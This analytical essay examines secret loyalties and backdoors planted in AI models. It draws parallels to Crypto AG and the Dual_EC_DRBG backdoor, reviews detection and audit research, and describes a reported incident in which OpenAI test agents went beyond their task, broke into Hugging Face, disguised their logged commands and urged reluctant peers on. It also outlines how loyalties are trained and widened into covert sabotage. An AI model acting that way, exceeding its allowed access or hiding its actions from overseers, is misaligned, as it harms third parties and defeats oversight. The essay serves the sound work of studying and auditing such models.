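A model with a broad loyalty doesn't need orders, but it may still need contact with whoever it is loyal to, because their interests change. A government that wants a neighbour's pipeline delayed in March may want it finished by October, for reasons that arose after the model's training. The model's weights don't update to reflect the new aim, and a message that reaches the model in one conversation doesn't normally carry over to the thousands of others going on at the same time.

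If the principal is famous, the model can partly work out what he wants from his public statements, without a secret channel. Grok 4 did something similar when it searched for Musk's views. But people seldom publish their secret plans, and a politician's public statements can be the opposite of what he wants.

It is also unclear how a model would apply "advancing someone's interests." If the principal gave an order that would expose the plot, a model that serves him by obeying would carry it out, while one that serves his underlying aims would refuse. If the attackers trained the model to be loyal to an office such as the presidency, an election might transfer that loyalty to their opponents, while a model loyal to a particular person could remain so after he stopped being useful to them. The operators of a backdoored cipher machine avoid these problems because they can apply their current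 policy each time they read a message.

If the model gives the principal's instructions special weight, it needs a way to identify who is giving them. It might rely on a password, questions that only the principal could answer, or his writing style. The xz backdoor solved this problem with a secret key that others could not forge by studying the code. A language model that infers identity from text offers no such guarantee, so other people could pose as the principal, including investigators who want to see how it responds. Crypto AG's weakened ciphers could not distinguish one eavesdropper from another, so the Maximator countries could exploit them too.

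### The cost of delegating judgement

The designers of a weak cipher can check their work by breaking a few messages, and the same attack will work on the next one because the mathematics is the same. Someone who trains a loyalty into a model cannot be as sure of the result, because the training examples cover a limited number of situations and more than one goal usually fits them. An attacker who wants a model to favour North Korea in conversations about sanctions might get one that favours authoritarian governments in general. Users would notice that sooner, and it might not help North Korea much.

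This kind of error is called misgeneralisation. In the best-known example, from 2025, Betley and colleagues trained language models on examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. The examples contained nothing about politics or ethics, yet the trained models gave hostile answers on unrelated subjects, including claims that AIs should enslave humans. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment. It did not appear when they changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The models seem to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would deceive its users, as well as learning to write insecure code.

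An attacker who trains a model to be loyal may also teach it something unintended. The attacker has to solve a version of the problem honest developers face, which is getting a model to pursue one intended goal in untested situations. If the attacker fails without realising it and gives the model real power, both the attacker and the public could lose to a model that pursues something else. Some attackers might accept that risk for a chance at an extremely powerful model that serves them.

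The loyalties that researchers have built so far often fail to produce the intended behaviour. When Lamerton and Roger checked 20 outputs by hand for each size of model in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, they found the behaviour in 40% at 1.5 billion weights, 50% at 7 billion and 40% at 32 billion. Even before any loyalty training, the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers to extreme prompts 70% of the time. With samples of 20 these figures are rough, but they suggest a difference from a weakened cipher, which is weak in every message.

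### The argument over how hard a general loyalty is to instil

Joe Kwon, first author of *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, has argued about this with a commenter on one of his essays. Kwon had written that a general loyalty is probably harder to instil than a trigger backdoor, because the model must learn who the principal is, what would advance their interests in many settings, and how to apply this to new situations.

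The commenter strongly disagreed. He imagined telling a model that it was secretly loyal to the Chinese Communist Party and that any unexpected mention of bluebells was a signal to act. The model would already know what the party is, roughly what it wants and how a secret loyalist behaves, so nobody would have to train this in. He conceded that an invented organisation might be harder. He also cited an experiment in which researchers trained a model to answer as Adolf Hitler whenever a request came in a certain format. The training data contained only harmless biographical details, such as the name of his dog, and the model supplied the rest of the persona.

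Kwon accepted the point about knowledge and withdrew his earlier wording. He maintained that knowing how a loyalist behaves is different from being disposed to behave like one, and that an attacker using poisoned data has to create the disposition. For example, he argued, a model trained on conversations in which users openly want to help the party might not sabotage code for an American drone programme. The commenter replied that models' training data describes many people with hidden agendas, from advertisers to disloyal employees, so a little training should bring out that pattern. He agreed that running the training would settle the question.

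The commenter is probably right that a lack of knowledge is no obstacle. But his bluebell example doesn't show that a poisoned model would act on its goal, because the instruction stays in the model's context throughout, and a poisoned model would have no such reminder. The Hitler experiment is stronger evidence because it did use training, but imitating a famous person's answers is very different from weighing risks on a principal's behalf. The difficulty also depends on who is attacking. Kwon's argument is about poisoned data, but an insider who could alter the written principles that a developer uses to train its models might implant a general goal with much less effort, because the developer's training process is designed to make such principles apply broadly.

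### What researchers have built so far

When Lamerton and Roger published their paper in May 2026, researchers had publicly built only narrow secret loyalties. Their models encouraged extreme action, such as political violence, when a user both supported the principal and showed extreme intent.

A later forum post, *Constitutional AI widens narrow secret loyalty of LLMs*, started from the smallest of these models and tried to widen its range of actions. Constitutional AI is a training method in which one model judges another's answers against a written list of principles. Developers normally use it to make models safer, but here the principles rewarded varied covert help for the principal. In the first stage, the judge, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, criticised the model's answers, and the experimenters trained the model on revised versions. In the second, the judge scored new answers, and the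 experimenters trained the model on those scores.

The experimenters sorted the model's responses into five kinds of sabotage and measured how evenly they were spread, using Shannon entropy, which is higher when no single kind dominates. Entropy rose from 0.54 to 0.68 after the first stage of training and to 0.81 after the second. A new kind of sabotage appeared, in which the model attacked the credibility of the principal's opponents. The model also became more selective about when to act. Its score for ignoring requests that favoured a decoy principal rose from 74% to 92%.

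The experiment widened the range of loyal actions but deliberately kept the conditions that trigger them narrow. Because the reward was partly for variety, more varied responses don't show that the model was choosing whichever one would help the principal most. The experiment also covered only one small model and one principal, and another model did nearly all the scoring. It required far more control over training than someone who can only plant documents on the web would have.

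One person, Shamsi, has publicly claimed to go further. *Secret-Loyalty Model Organisms* offers small models for download, some with "broad" loyalties that activate by themselves on relevant topics. The claim comes from the models' description page and has not been independently tested, and activating on relevant topics is still some way from assessing every situation for an opportunity to act. *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, a project description from the research training programme MATS, includes how broadly a built loyalty can activate and act among the topics participants will explore.

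### Agents that acted without orders or a principal

Current models can do much of an operator's work unprompted, as events at OpenAI in July 2026 showed. The company was running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some whose tasks turned out to be impossible began leaving messages for one another on an internal server that distributed software packages. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on this improvised message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

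The steps resembled the intelligence agency's routine. One AI agent found exposed Hugging Face credentials and shared them with others. Other agents found a way to run commands on the company's servers. Some coordinated the timing, and one asked the rest to hold off while it prepared to copy out data. Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed".

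The agents were technically skilled but had much poorer judgement. They worked out how to generate the flags within hours, but they believed that the automated scorer would read their records and reject a flag obtained by cheating. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test contained no such check, so the break-in could not have improved any agent's score. The agents also found a way to make their records show one command while they ran another, and they used it in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 records the investigators examined, apparently as small trials. Greenblatt (2026), in his own summary of the investigation, writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

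The agents were trying to pass a test, and nobody had trained them to serve a hidden party, so they were not acting out of loyalty to a principal. OpenAI attributes the behaviour partly to training runs that rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating. It believes the secret messaging grew out of legitimate training in teamwork, which makes the incident a real case of trained behaviour spreading to places its developers did not intend. The agents were also poor at deciding whose wishes to follow. When one hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

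Earlier in 2026, Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for an attacker. After July, it is hard to say that models lack agency. It remains unknown whether an attacker could direct the same persistence towards a principal's interests and keep it directed there through further training.

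## Finding the hidden part in code and in model weights

A model that chooses when to act on a hidden loyalty can behave well through any number of tests, so an investigator would prefer to look inside it. Code is easier to read than billions of weights, but inspecting a product does not always settle whether it has a backdoor. The Swiss signals office took a Crypto AG machine apart and could neither prove nor refute the charge against it. Researchers have also located hidden behaviour inside models without knowing in advance what it was. Dual_EC_DRBG, the random number generator Juniper used in its firewalls, shows how far inspection of a product can go.

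### How Dual_EC_DRBG works

Encryption depends on random numbers that an eavesdropper can't guess. A computer collects a little physical randomness, and a generator stretches it into a long stream of numbers. The generator has a secret internal number, called its state, which it updates as it runs. When two computers set up a secure connection, they send some of the stream unencrypted and use some of it as secret keys. Anyone who learns the state can compute everything the generator produces afterwards.

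The American standards body NIST published Dual_EC_DRBG as part of a standard in June 2006. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, trace its history and set out the mathematics. The standard fixes two points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get another. Multiplying P by a whole number s means adding together s copies of P. Computers do this quickly even when s is enormous, but working backwards from the point sP to the number s is infeasible. Writing x(sP) for the first coordinate of sP, each round has two steps:

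1. The generator replaces its state s with x(sP).
2. With the new s, it computes x(sQ), removes the top 16 of the 256 bits, and outputs the other 240.

Since neither step is reversible in practice, the output seems to give away nothing about the state. But suppose an attacker knows a number e such that P = eQ. The attacker sees one output and tries every possible value of the 16 missing bits, which makes 2^16, or 65,536, candidates for x(sQ). About half of them match no point on the curve. The right one gives the point R = sQ, and multiplying it by e gives

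eR = e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP.

The first coordinate of sP is the generator's next state. The attacker finds the right candidate by checking each one's predictions against the next stretch of output, and can then predict all later output, including the secret keys.

A number e with P = eQ must exist, because the curve has a prime number of points. An outsider can't compute e, but whoever chose the points could have picked a secret number d, published Q = dP, and inverted d to get e, as Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* explains.

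### What outsiders could tell from the standard

Microsoft researchers Shumow and Ferguson presented this attack, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They replaced Q with a point whose key they knew, and found that 32 bytes of output were always enough to identify the state. They did not know how the standard's Q was chosen, so they could not tell whether its designer held the key. They wrote in their slides that they were not accusing NIST of deliberately planting a backdoor.

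People who saw the same mathematics disagreed about what it meant. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, wrote that the Dual EC random number generator had a weakness that "can only be described as a backdoor". In the comments on the blog post *Is there a backdoor in NIST's SP800-90 Dual Ec pseudorandom number generator?* (2007), one reader concluded that the NSA had tried, incompetently, to cheat everyone, while another thought a real backdoor unlikely. NIST kept the generator in its standard and wrote to Schneier that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers.

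The available evidence about the key came from people and documents. In October 2004, John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked Don Johnson, a colleague on the project, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. He added that the NSA had rejected another way of generating it and had not allowed him to discuss the idea publicly. These emails became public in 2014. In September 2013, the New York Times had reported that classified NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC_DRBG the default in its software library.

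Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, gave an innocent explanation in 2014. He said the agency wanted the generator in the standard for its own use and expected nobody else to choose anything so slow. This is hard to reconcile with the reported payment to RSA, but the mathematics doesn't rule it out. The real e has never become public, so when Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and others attacked working software in 2014, they too had to substitute their own points. They recovered the generator's state in a few seconds from one version of RSA's library and in about three hours, at worst, from Microsoft's.

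Even a change to the standard that helped an attacker had an official justification. In the 2006 version, a program could mix fresh input into the state between requests, which often broke the attack. A March 2007 revision added another update to the state, which made the attack work again. The stated reason was to protect the latest random number if somebody later stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler change that would have protected that number better without restoring the backdoor.

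The published design let outsiders demonstrate its weakness fourteen months after NIST standardised it, but they could not tell from it whether anyone had intended the weakness. Two employees of the company Certicom had found the weakness by January 2005. A master password hidden in a firewall is stronger evidence of intent, because it is harder to explain innocently than a constant of unstated origin. Source code can also be incomplete evidence, since a rigged compiler can insert a backdoor that appears nowhere in the source, as Ken Thompson demonstrated in 1984.

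A cautious customer could switch to another generator without settling the question of intent, because the possibility of a key was reason enough. NIST could also have removed the doubt by generating a new Q with a public procedure that left nobody knowing e. Instead, it described such a procedure in an appendix and advised against using it. Products that used their own points could not get federal certification.

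### What is visible in the weights

Someone who tampers with an AI system may hide malicious code in the model's files. Microsoft distinguishes this from poisoning, which puts the behaviour into the weights, and notes that ordinary malware scanners are the first defence against hidden code. An engineer reading the code of a rigged firewall can eventually find the line that compares the typed password with the secret one, but a model's weights contain no such line. A model produces an answer by multiplying and adding billions of numbers, and those that help it favour one supplier may also help it write recipes. An investigator who has the files can repeat the whole calculation exactly without learning what any part of it is for.

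Investigators can, however, read some of what happens inside a model. As a model processes text, it produces intermediate results called activations, and patterns in these often correspond to something recognisable, such as a language or a topic. *LLM Forensics* (2026), a study from the French research institute Inria, examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switch from English to French or German when a fixed trigger sequence appears. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many separate features, to look for features that distinguished prompts containing the trigger from similar prompts without it. Some did so almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the language switch. The researchers could stop the switch by suppressing features in the main channel that carries information between the model's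 layers. An investigator who finds a suspicious pattern therefore has to interfere with it and see whether the behaviour changes.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Much of the work on finding hidden behaviour has searched for triggers. Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, was designed for classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as images into a fixed list of categories. Suppose someone has trained a classifier to label any road sign with a small yellow sticker as a speed limit. Getting a classifier to label a stop sign that way would normally require changing much of the picture, but here a small patch is enough. For each category, Neural Cleanse computes the smallest change that makes the classifier assign inputs to it, and flags any category that needs a far smaller change than the others. The user does not need to know the trigger, but the method relies on the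 list of categories being short enough to try one by one, and on a small change working for almost any input.

Language models answer in open-ended text, and the trigger can be any phrase. They read text in fragments called tokens, and many have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, so there are over 3 × 10^22 possible five-token triggers. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that has the model generate candidate triggers, which avoids searching through every possibility.

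Poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned examples unusually well, and the scanner exploits this. Given only the markers that normally come before a user's message, such a model will often write out one of these examples, including the trigger. The scanner prompts the model this way with 510 different settings and collects the phrases that recur. It then puts pieces of these phrases in front of ordinary prompts and measures three effects typical of a trigger: the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes less varied, and the output departs from what it would otherwise have written. Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

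Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In 41 of them the trigger produced a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner found a working trigger in 36 of those. In the other six the trigger made the model write insecure code, a more variable behaviour, and the scanner found a working trigger in five of those. The scanner often recovered only part of the trigger, but that was enough because many of the models responded to fragments. One working trigger it found for insecure code looked nothing like the original.

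The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%, which would be a nuisance for anyone scanning a public library of thousands of models.

The search requires no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour, but the final test needs a way to score a change in behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues scored the fixed sentence by the similarity between responses and the code with an automatic vulnerability checker. They suggest that others could design scores for other behaviours, but that requires some idea of what those behaviours might be. The scanner also needs the model's files, so an outsider can't use it on a model that a company offers only over the internet. The search benefits when a model responds to near misses of the trigger, but Bullwinkel and colleagues concede that an attacker could train a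 model to ignore them.

*From Poisoned to Aware* instead tries to recover the trigger by further training the poisoned model to infer and output it.

### A loyalty without a fixed trigger

The Microsoft scanner looks for a fixed trigger, and a broad loyalty has none. The poisoned examples don't have to share a phrase that would recur in the leaked text, and the prompt contains no trigger for the model to process separately from the rest. Because the model acts differently each time, its output doesn't collapse into a few responses. Comparing its answers with and without a candidate phrase doesn't help either, since the model is loyal in both cases.

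Leaks might still help if an attacker taught the loyalty through many examples about one principal. The model might memorise some of those examples as well, and an analyst who read them might notice what they had in common. The Microsoft tests did not cover this.

The term "triggerless" can mislead. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors from models, uses it for backdoors that respond to a topic, a meaning or a writing style instead of a particular phrase. The attacker has still fixed the condition in advance, so these backdoors are narrower than a loyalty that the model applies case by case. Even so, they are difficult to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues had the advantage of knowing the harmful action when they tried to work out which circumstances would trigger it. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

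Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, had more success with a method that doesn't try to reconstruct the trigger. They train a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on around ten thousand ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect model's normal processing but not the hidden part, because ordinary prompts never activate it. They then run both models on 518 groups of varied prompts and rank the groups by how much the models differ.

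One of their test models quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter stood out by six standard deviations, and prompts that expressed obsession with another fictional world stood out by nearly three. An investigator could have worked out the condition from these related prompts without ever trying one that met it. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried the Microsoft approach on a backdoor of their own, they found only weak signs of memorised poisoned training data. Their method gave a signal on all eight backdoored models they tested, though none had more than about 9 billion weights.

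Haselhorst and colleagues also acted as the attacker and trained the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to those of a clean model. The prompts about Harry Potter then stood out less, but the backdoor worked less than half the time. They call this analysis preliminary because it covered only one backdoor.

The method depends on ordinary prompts leaving the hidden behaviour inactive, and the paper states that behaviour without a narrow condition is out of scope. A model with a broad loyalty may consider its principal's interests in every conversation, including the ones used to train the copy. The copy would then learn to do the same, and the difference between the models would shrink or vanish. The difference might reappear in the rare conversations where the loyal model decided to act, if the test prompts included any.

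A monitor could instead watch for signs that a model is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review of these defences, treats this as a separate problem from finding a trigger. It cites experiments with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. Given one prompt on which a model was about to carry out its planted behaviour and one on which it was not, the probes scored the first higher more than 99% of the time. Some worked even though their training examples contained no information about the trigger. In principle, this approach suits a broad loyalty better than trigger reconstruction does, because it needs no fixed phrase. But the models in those experiments had fixed triggers, and the review warns that an attacker could train a model against a known probe.

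### The proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Better detection methods may not always help. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that for some backdoors in classifiers, no feasible test exists. They imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a program for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the program approves it. The firm could sell this service to applicants. The paper has two main results, one about testing the program from outside and one about examining its weights.

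The result about testing from outside applies to every kind of classifier. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Modern cryptography already makes this assumption. Under it, an auditor who can submit inputs and see the answers will not find any input on which the backdoored program differs from the honest one. Reading the program's code would not help the auditor find such an input, but it might well reveal that something odd was there, since Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to disguise the added part.

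Their other result is stronger but covers far fewer models. Even an auditor with all the weights and training data has no efficient way to tell a backdoored network from a clean one, although the two are not identical. The proof applies to networks with a single hidden layer of randomly chosen features, where training adjusts only how the network combines those features. The dishonest firm runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. For one type of network, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, an assumption that several newer ciphers also rely on. For the other type, the proof assumes that sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a faint pattern in noisy data, is hard.

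A language model has many layers, and training adjusts the weights in all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call the second result a proof of concept, and leave open whether a backdoor hidden this well could survive further training. They also think backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably fail such a strict standard of undetectability. Still, the result shows that an investigator with full access to a model's weights may never find what someone has hidden there. It also goes further than Dual_EC_DRBG, where everyone could see that a key existed and wondered only whether somebody had it.

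But the theorem does not settle the case of a general loyalty, because it covers passive backdoors, which do nothing until someone with the key supplies an altered input. The guarantee depends on this passivity, since a program that is indistinguishable from an honest one must give the same answers on practically all ordinary inputs. A model with a general loyalty must eventually answer some ordinary requests differently to benefit its principal, and an auditor could come across those requests. The auditor may not recognise slanted advice, and the model may behave well when a request looks like a test, but the theorem doesn't show that these difficulties are insurmountable.

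The theorem is more worrying for a loyalty that a password activates. An attacker who controlled all of training might be able to put the loyalty behind a cryptographic check that testers could never pass by guessing. Someone who can only plant documents on the web would have little chance of building such a check. The proof covers classifiers, and extending it to a model with this kind of loyalty would take further work.

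Goldwasser and colleagues suggest verifying how a firm trained a model instead of searching the finished model. The firm could supply a mathematical proof that it had run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, but this would not be enough if the firm had also chosen the random numbers. Customers of Dual_EC_DRBG had the same problem with the constant Q. They could check every calculation the generator made, but they still needed to know where Q had come from.

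### What a loyal model has to represent

To serve a principal in many different situations, a model with a broad loyalty has to tell the principal apart from everyone else, have some idea of what the principal wants, and give those wishes special weight. A trigger backdoor requires none of this because it is only a trained link from a phrase to an act. A white-box audit, which examines a model's weights or activations, could therefore look for a broad loyalty by checking for special treatment of one party.

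An investigator might give a model a thousand purchasing decisions that differ only in the supplier's home country, and compare the activations. If one country's name regularly changed how the model processed the risk of somebody checking its work, that would be a strong reason to look further. The investigator could repeat this for each name on the short list of plausible principals. Evidence might appear even when the model does nothing wrong. A model that holds back until a better opportunity still has to evaluate the present one, and this could leave traces in its activations even though its answer is good.

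This argument is promising, but finding that a model represents a principal is easy and is weak evidence of loyalty, since models without implanted loyalties also represent the likely principals. The investigator has to show that the model favors the principal's interests, and models treat parties differently for many reasons. A purchasing model, for example, should treat North Korea differently from Norway because North Korea is under sanctions. To judge how much difference is normal, the investigator would want a comparable model that certainly has no implanted loyalty, and there may not be one.

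A model might favour its principal through hundreds of small learned habits, with no single feature behind them. If investigators did find such a feature, they would still have to show that it affected the model's behaviour, as the Inria researchers had to with their trigger features. The model might also represent the principal only by a description, such as "whoever runs the company that made me", in which case a search by name could miss the principal.

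The question of intent would also remain open. Haselhorst and colleagues found that two Chinese models diverged from their reference models on politically sensitive topics, Qwen2.5 clearly and DeepSeek faintly. They declined to conclude that anyone had deliberately installed censorship, because comparing activations can't distinguish that from other effects of training. Suspicion alone was enough reason to drop Dual_EC_DRBG, but it is less useful for models, because any two differ in many unexplained ways. A customer who rejected every model with an unexplained difference would have to reject them all.

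The argument helps most with broad loyalties, where trigger reconstruction is weakest. It doesn't help with the drone that fails to fire when it detects a certain marker, because the drone needs no representation of whom it serves, so there is none to find. A loyalty triggered by a password is an intermediate case. Once the loyalty is active, the model has to treat its principal as special, but until then it may process the principal's name exactly as a model without the loyalty would. An investigator might therefore have to find the password before there was any special treatment to detect.

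## What audits of models with planted goals have found

Researchers test audits by planting a goal in a model and asking investigators who don't know the goal to find it. They use planted goals because no one has publicly confirmed a deployed model with an implanted loyalty. The investigators' task is much like the one the Swiss signals office faced with its suspect Crypto AG machine, except that the researchers know the goal and can check the answer.

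### Four teams and a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a goal and conceal it, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. Its goal was to do whatever it believed reward models wrongly reward, even when users would not want it. Reward models are programs that score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters, and they make mistakes. *Diff Mining* (2026), a later paper on auditing tools, counts 52 of these supposed mistakes, including rewarding chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong.

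Three of the teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only send messages and read the replies, and it failed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders to look for revealing features in the model's activations, used prompts that got around its training to conceal the goal, and searched the training data.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite this contrast as evidence that an audit's success depends on access. The contrast is suggestive, but only one team worked from outside. Because that team lacked both the weights and the training data, the result can't show which of them mattered. The training data was also unusually helpful, because it included documents that described the scoring mistakes in plain words. A spy agency that planted a loyalty would try to keep descriptions of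 it out of the data. The model's goal also served no principal, so the teams had no motive or beneficiary to look for.

### How much inside access helps

A human team can play this game only once per model, because afterwards it knows the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI investigator, which they could run repeatedly. They made 56 versions of a model with 70 billion weights, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained all of them not to confess. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, which is close to an implanted loyalty. Others included constant flattery and scepticism towards laws on AI.

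The investigator questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools, and ended every investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues counted an investigation as a success if any of the ten was right. The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone, and 58% of the time with its best tool. That tool used another AI model to write many fragments of text, outside the usual conversation format, for the model being tested to continue. The standard for success was lenient, since an auditor who gave a government ten different theories about a model would not have told it much.

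Tools for examining activations did worse than the best tools that used only text, though they sometimes helped a lot in a single case. On one version of the model that disliked AI laws, sparse autoencoders raised the success rate from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. But the investigator often failed to use what the tools revealed. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoders revealed features about the input format of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles.

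How a model was trained affected the investigator's success more than most of the tools did. The investigator succeeded in an average of 51.3% of attempts on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder of two kinds of training against confessing. The average was 22.2% for models that had learned from examples and received the stronger kind, and no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points on those models. Marks and colleagues' model had learned partly from descriptive documents, so their teams may have had one of the easier targets.

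Even the harder test models may be easier to investigate than a model with a real implanted loyalty. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that brief training on one subject leaves strong traces in a model's activations, which simple tools can read. Nearly all the test models in this field were made with this kind of training. If an insider at a developer worked a loyalty into the main training run, it might leave fainter traces.

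However, the investigator in *AuditBench* was a small model, and better ones now exist. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could pick out a suspicious model by reading its weights, without running it. GPT-6 Astra identified a model poisoned during training in all ten attempts. It did worse with one poisoned after training, and mostly concluded that this model had learned to end its answers too early, when in fact a trigger made it write gibberish. An investigator who reaches that conclusion has reason to distrust the model but would look for the wrong harm.

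Access to a model's internal activity probably matters most when the developer itself is a suspect. Goyal and colleagues simulated a dishonest developer who sometimes answered an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors with internal access were much better at noticing the substitution, and those without it could not make up the difference with more queries or a larger detection program. The models were small classifiers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other systems. The finding is still relevant to implanted loyalties because the heads of AI companies are among the most plausible principals, and they decide what an auditor gets to see.

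Outside investigators can have little access to an AI system, as the inquiry into OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face shows. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days in OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. By contrast, once the Swiss signals office had its Crypto AG machine, Crypto AG had no say in what the office's engineers did with it.

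### Asking a loyal model about its loyalty

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* is the most direct test of audits against implanted loyalties. Lamerton and Roger's three models have 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. In 200 conversations with extreme supporters of one real politician, whom the paper does not name, each model encouraged extreme action about 70% of the time. When users were equally extreme on behalf of another politician, the models did so at most once in 100 conversations. The behaviour was therefore common enough for an auditor to find by staging the right kind of conversation.

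Lamerton and Roger varied how much the auditor knew, in five steps. They began with static tests, which use prompts written in advance. Some of these asked the model outright whom it served. Others put words in its mouth, by starting its answer or a pretend private note for it to finish. The rest had it continue plain text or write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own. Each of the five techniques produced 30 responses per model at each step. Added up over the three models, the results for the first four steps were:

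| What the auditor knew | Responses that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 450 |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0 of 450 |
| The above, and what activates this loyalty | 0 of 450 |
| That secret loyalties exist, and who the principal is | 21 of 450 |

Naming the politician raised the detection rate from 0% to about 5%. Direct questions worked best, succeeding 10% to 17% of the time depending on the model. Starting the model's answer for it or supplying a private note never worked on these three models. The largest model was not clearly harder to catch than the smallest.

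These rates apply only if someone can recognise a true confession. An AI judge flagged 106 responses across all the models in the study, but when Lamerton and Roger checked them against what they had planted, only 71 were real. Models often invent a secret goal when a questioner presses them for one. An auditor in practice would have no record of the planted loyalty to check against, and so would have to take the 35 false confessions as seriously as the 71 true ones.

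Lamerton and Roger also tried Petri, an automated auditor that improvises whole conversations. It could hardly distinguish the loyal models from untouched ones until it was given both the politician's identity and the activating conditions. With both, it could sometimes provoke the behaviour, but even those results were hard to interpret because the smallest model had given loyal-looking answers before any loyalty training.

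The study covers small, openly available models with a narrow loyalty. Every test was black-box, and Lamerton and Roger think access to weights or activations might well have helped the auditors. The samples were also small. If a technique reveals a loyalty once in 200 responses, 30 responses will usually miss it, but a developer could easily collect 10,000. So the zeros show that brief questioning is nearly useless against models like these, but they are weaker evidence about longer questioning.

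### Working through a list of suspects

An auditor can list the likely principals but not every possible trigger, since any phrase can be a trigger. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls the specific principal a "tractable defensive foothold". The auditor picks a party from the list, stages situations in which that party's interests are at stake, and compares the model's answers with its answers about similar parties, which serve as controls.

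Naming a suspect helps more with a model than with a cipher machine, because the suspect's interests suggest what to test. Somebody who suspects that a model is loyal to North Korea, for example, would start by testing how it handles sanctions. Knowing which governments were said to be behind Crypto AG's weakened machines didn't tell the Swiss engineers which circuit to examine, because a machine rigged for the Americans could look the same as one rigged for the Soviets.

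Lamerton and Roger told the static auditor what activated their medium-sized model's loyalty, then gave it the name of either the true politician or one of four others. Naming the true politician produced a revealing response in 18% of 50 attempts, compared with 4% to 8% for the others. When they ran a similar comparison with Petri but withheld the activating conditions, the true name did not stand out. A list of suspects is therefore most useful to an auditor who already has some idea of what activates the loyalty.

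Banerjee's estimate of about 25 high-priority principals looks low. His categories include senior officials of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, officials in the United States and allied countries who might misuse a loyal model, and the leaders of AI companies. Five officials from each of the four rival states and one executive from each of five companies already make 25, before counting any American or allied officials. A principal can also be an agency, a company or a faction. Crypto AG's owners concealed their ownership through a structure in Liechtenstein, and an attacker could likewise have a model favour an obscure firm that only later turned out to be a front. Because Lamerton and Roger's models hardly ever acted for the wrong politician, auditors using a list that contained the principal's close allies but not the principal would probably find nothing.

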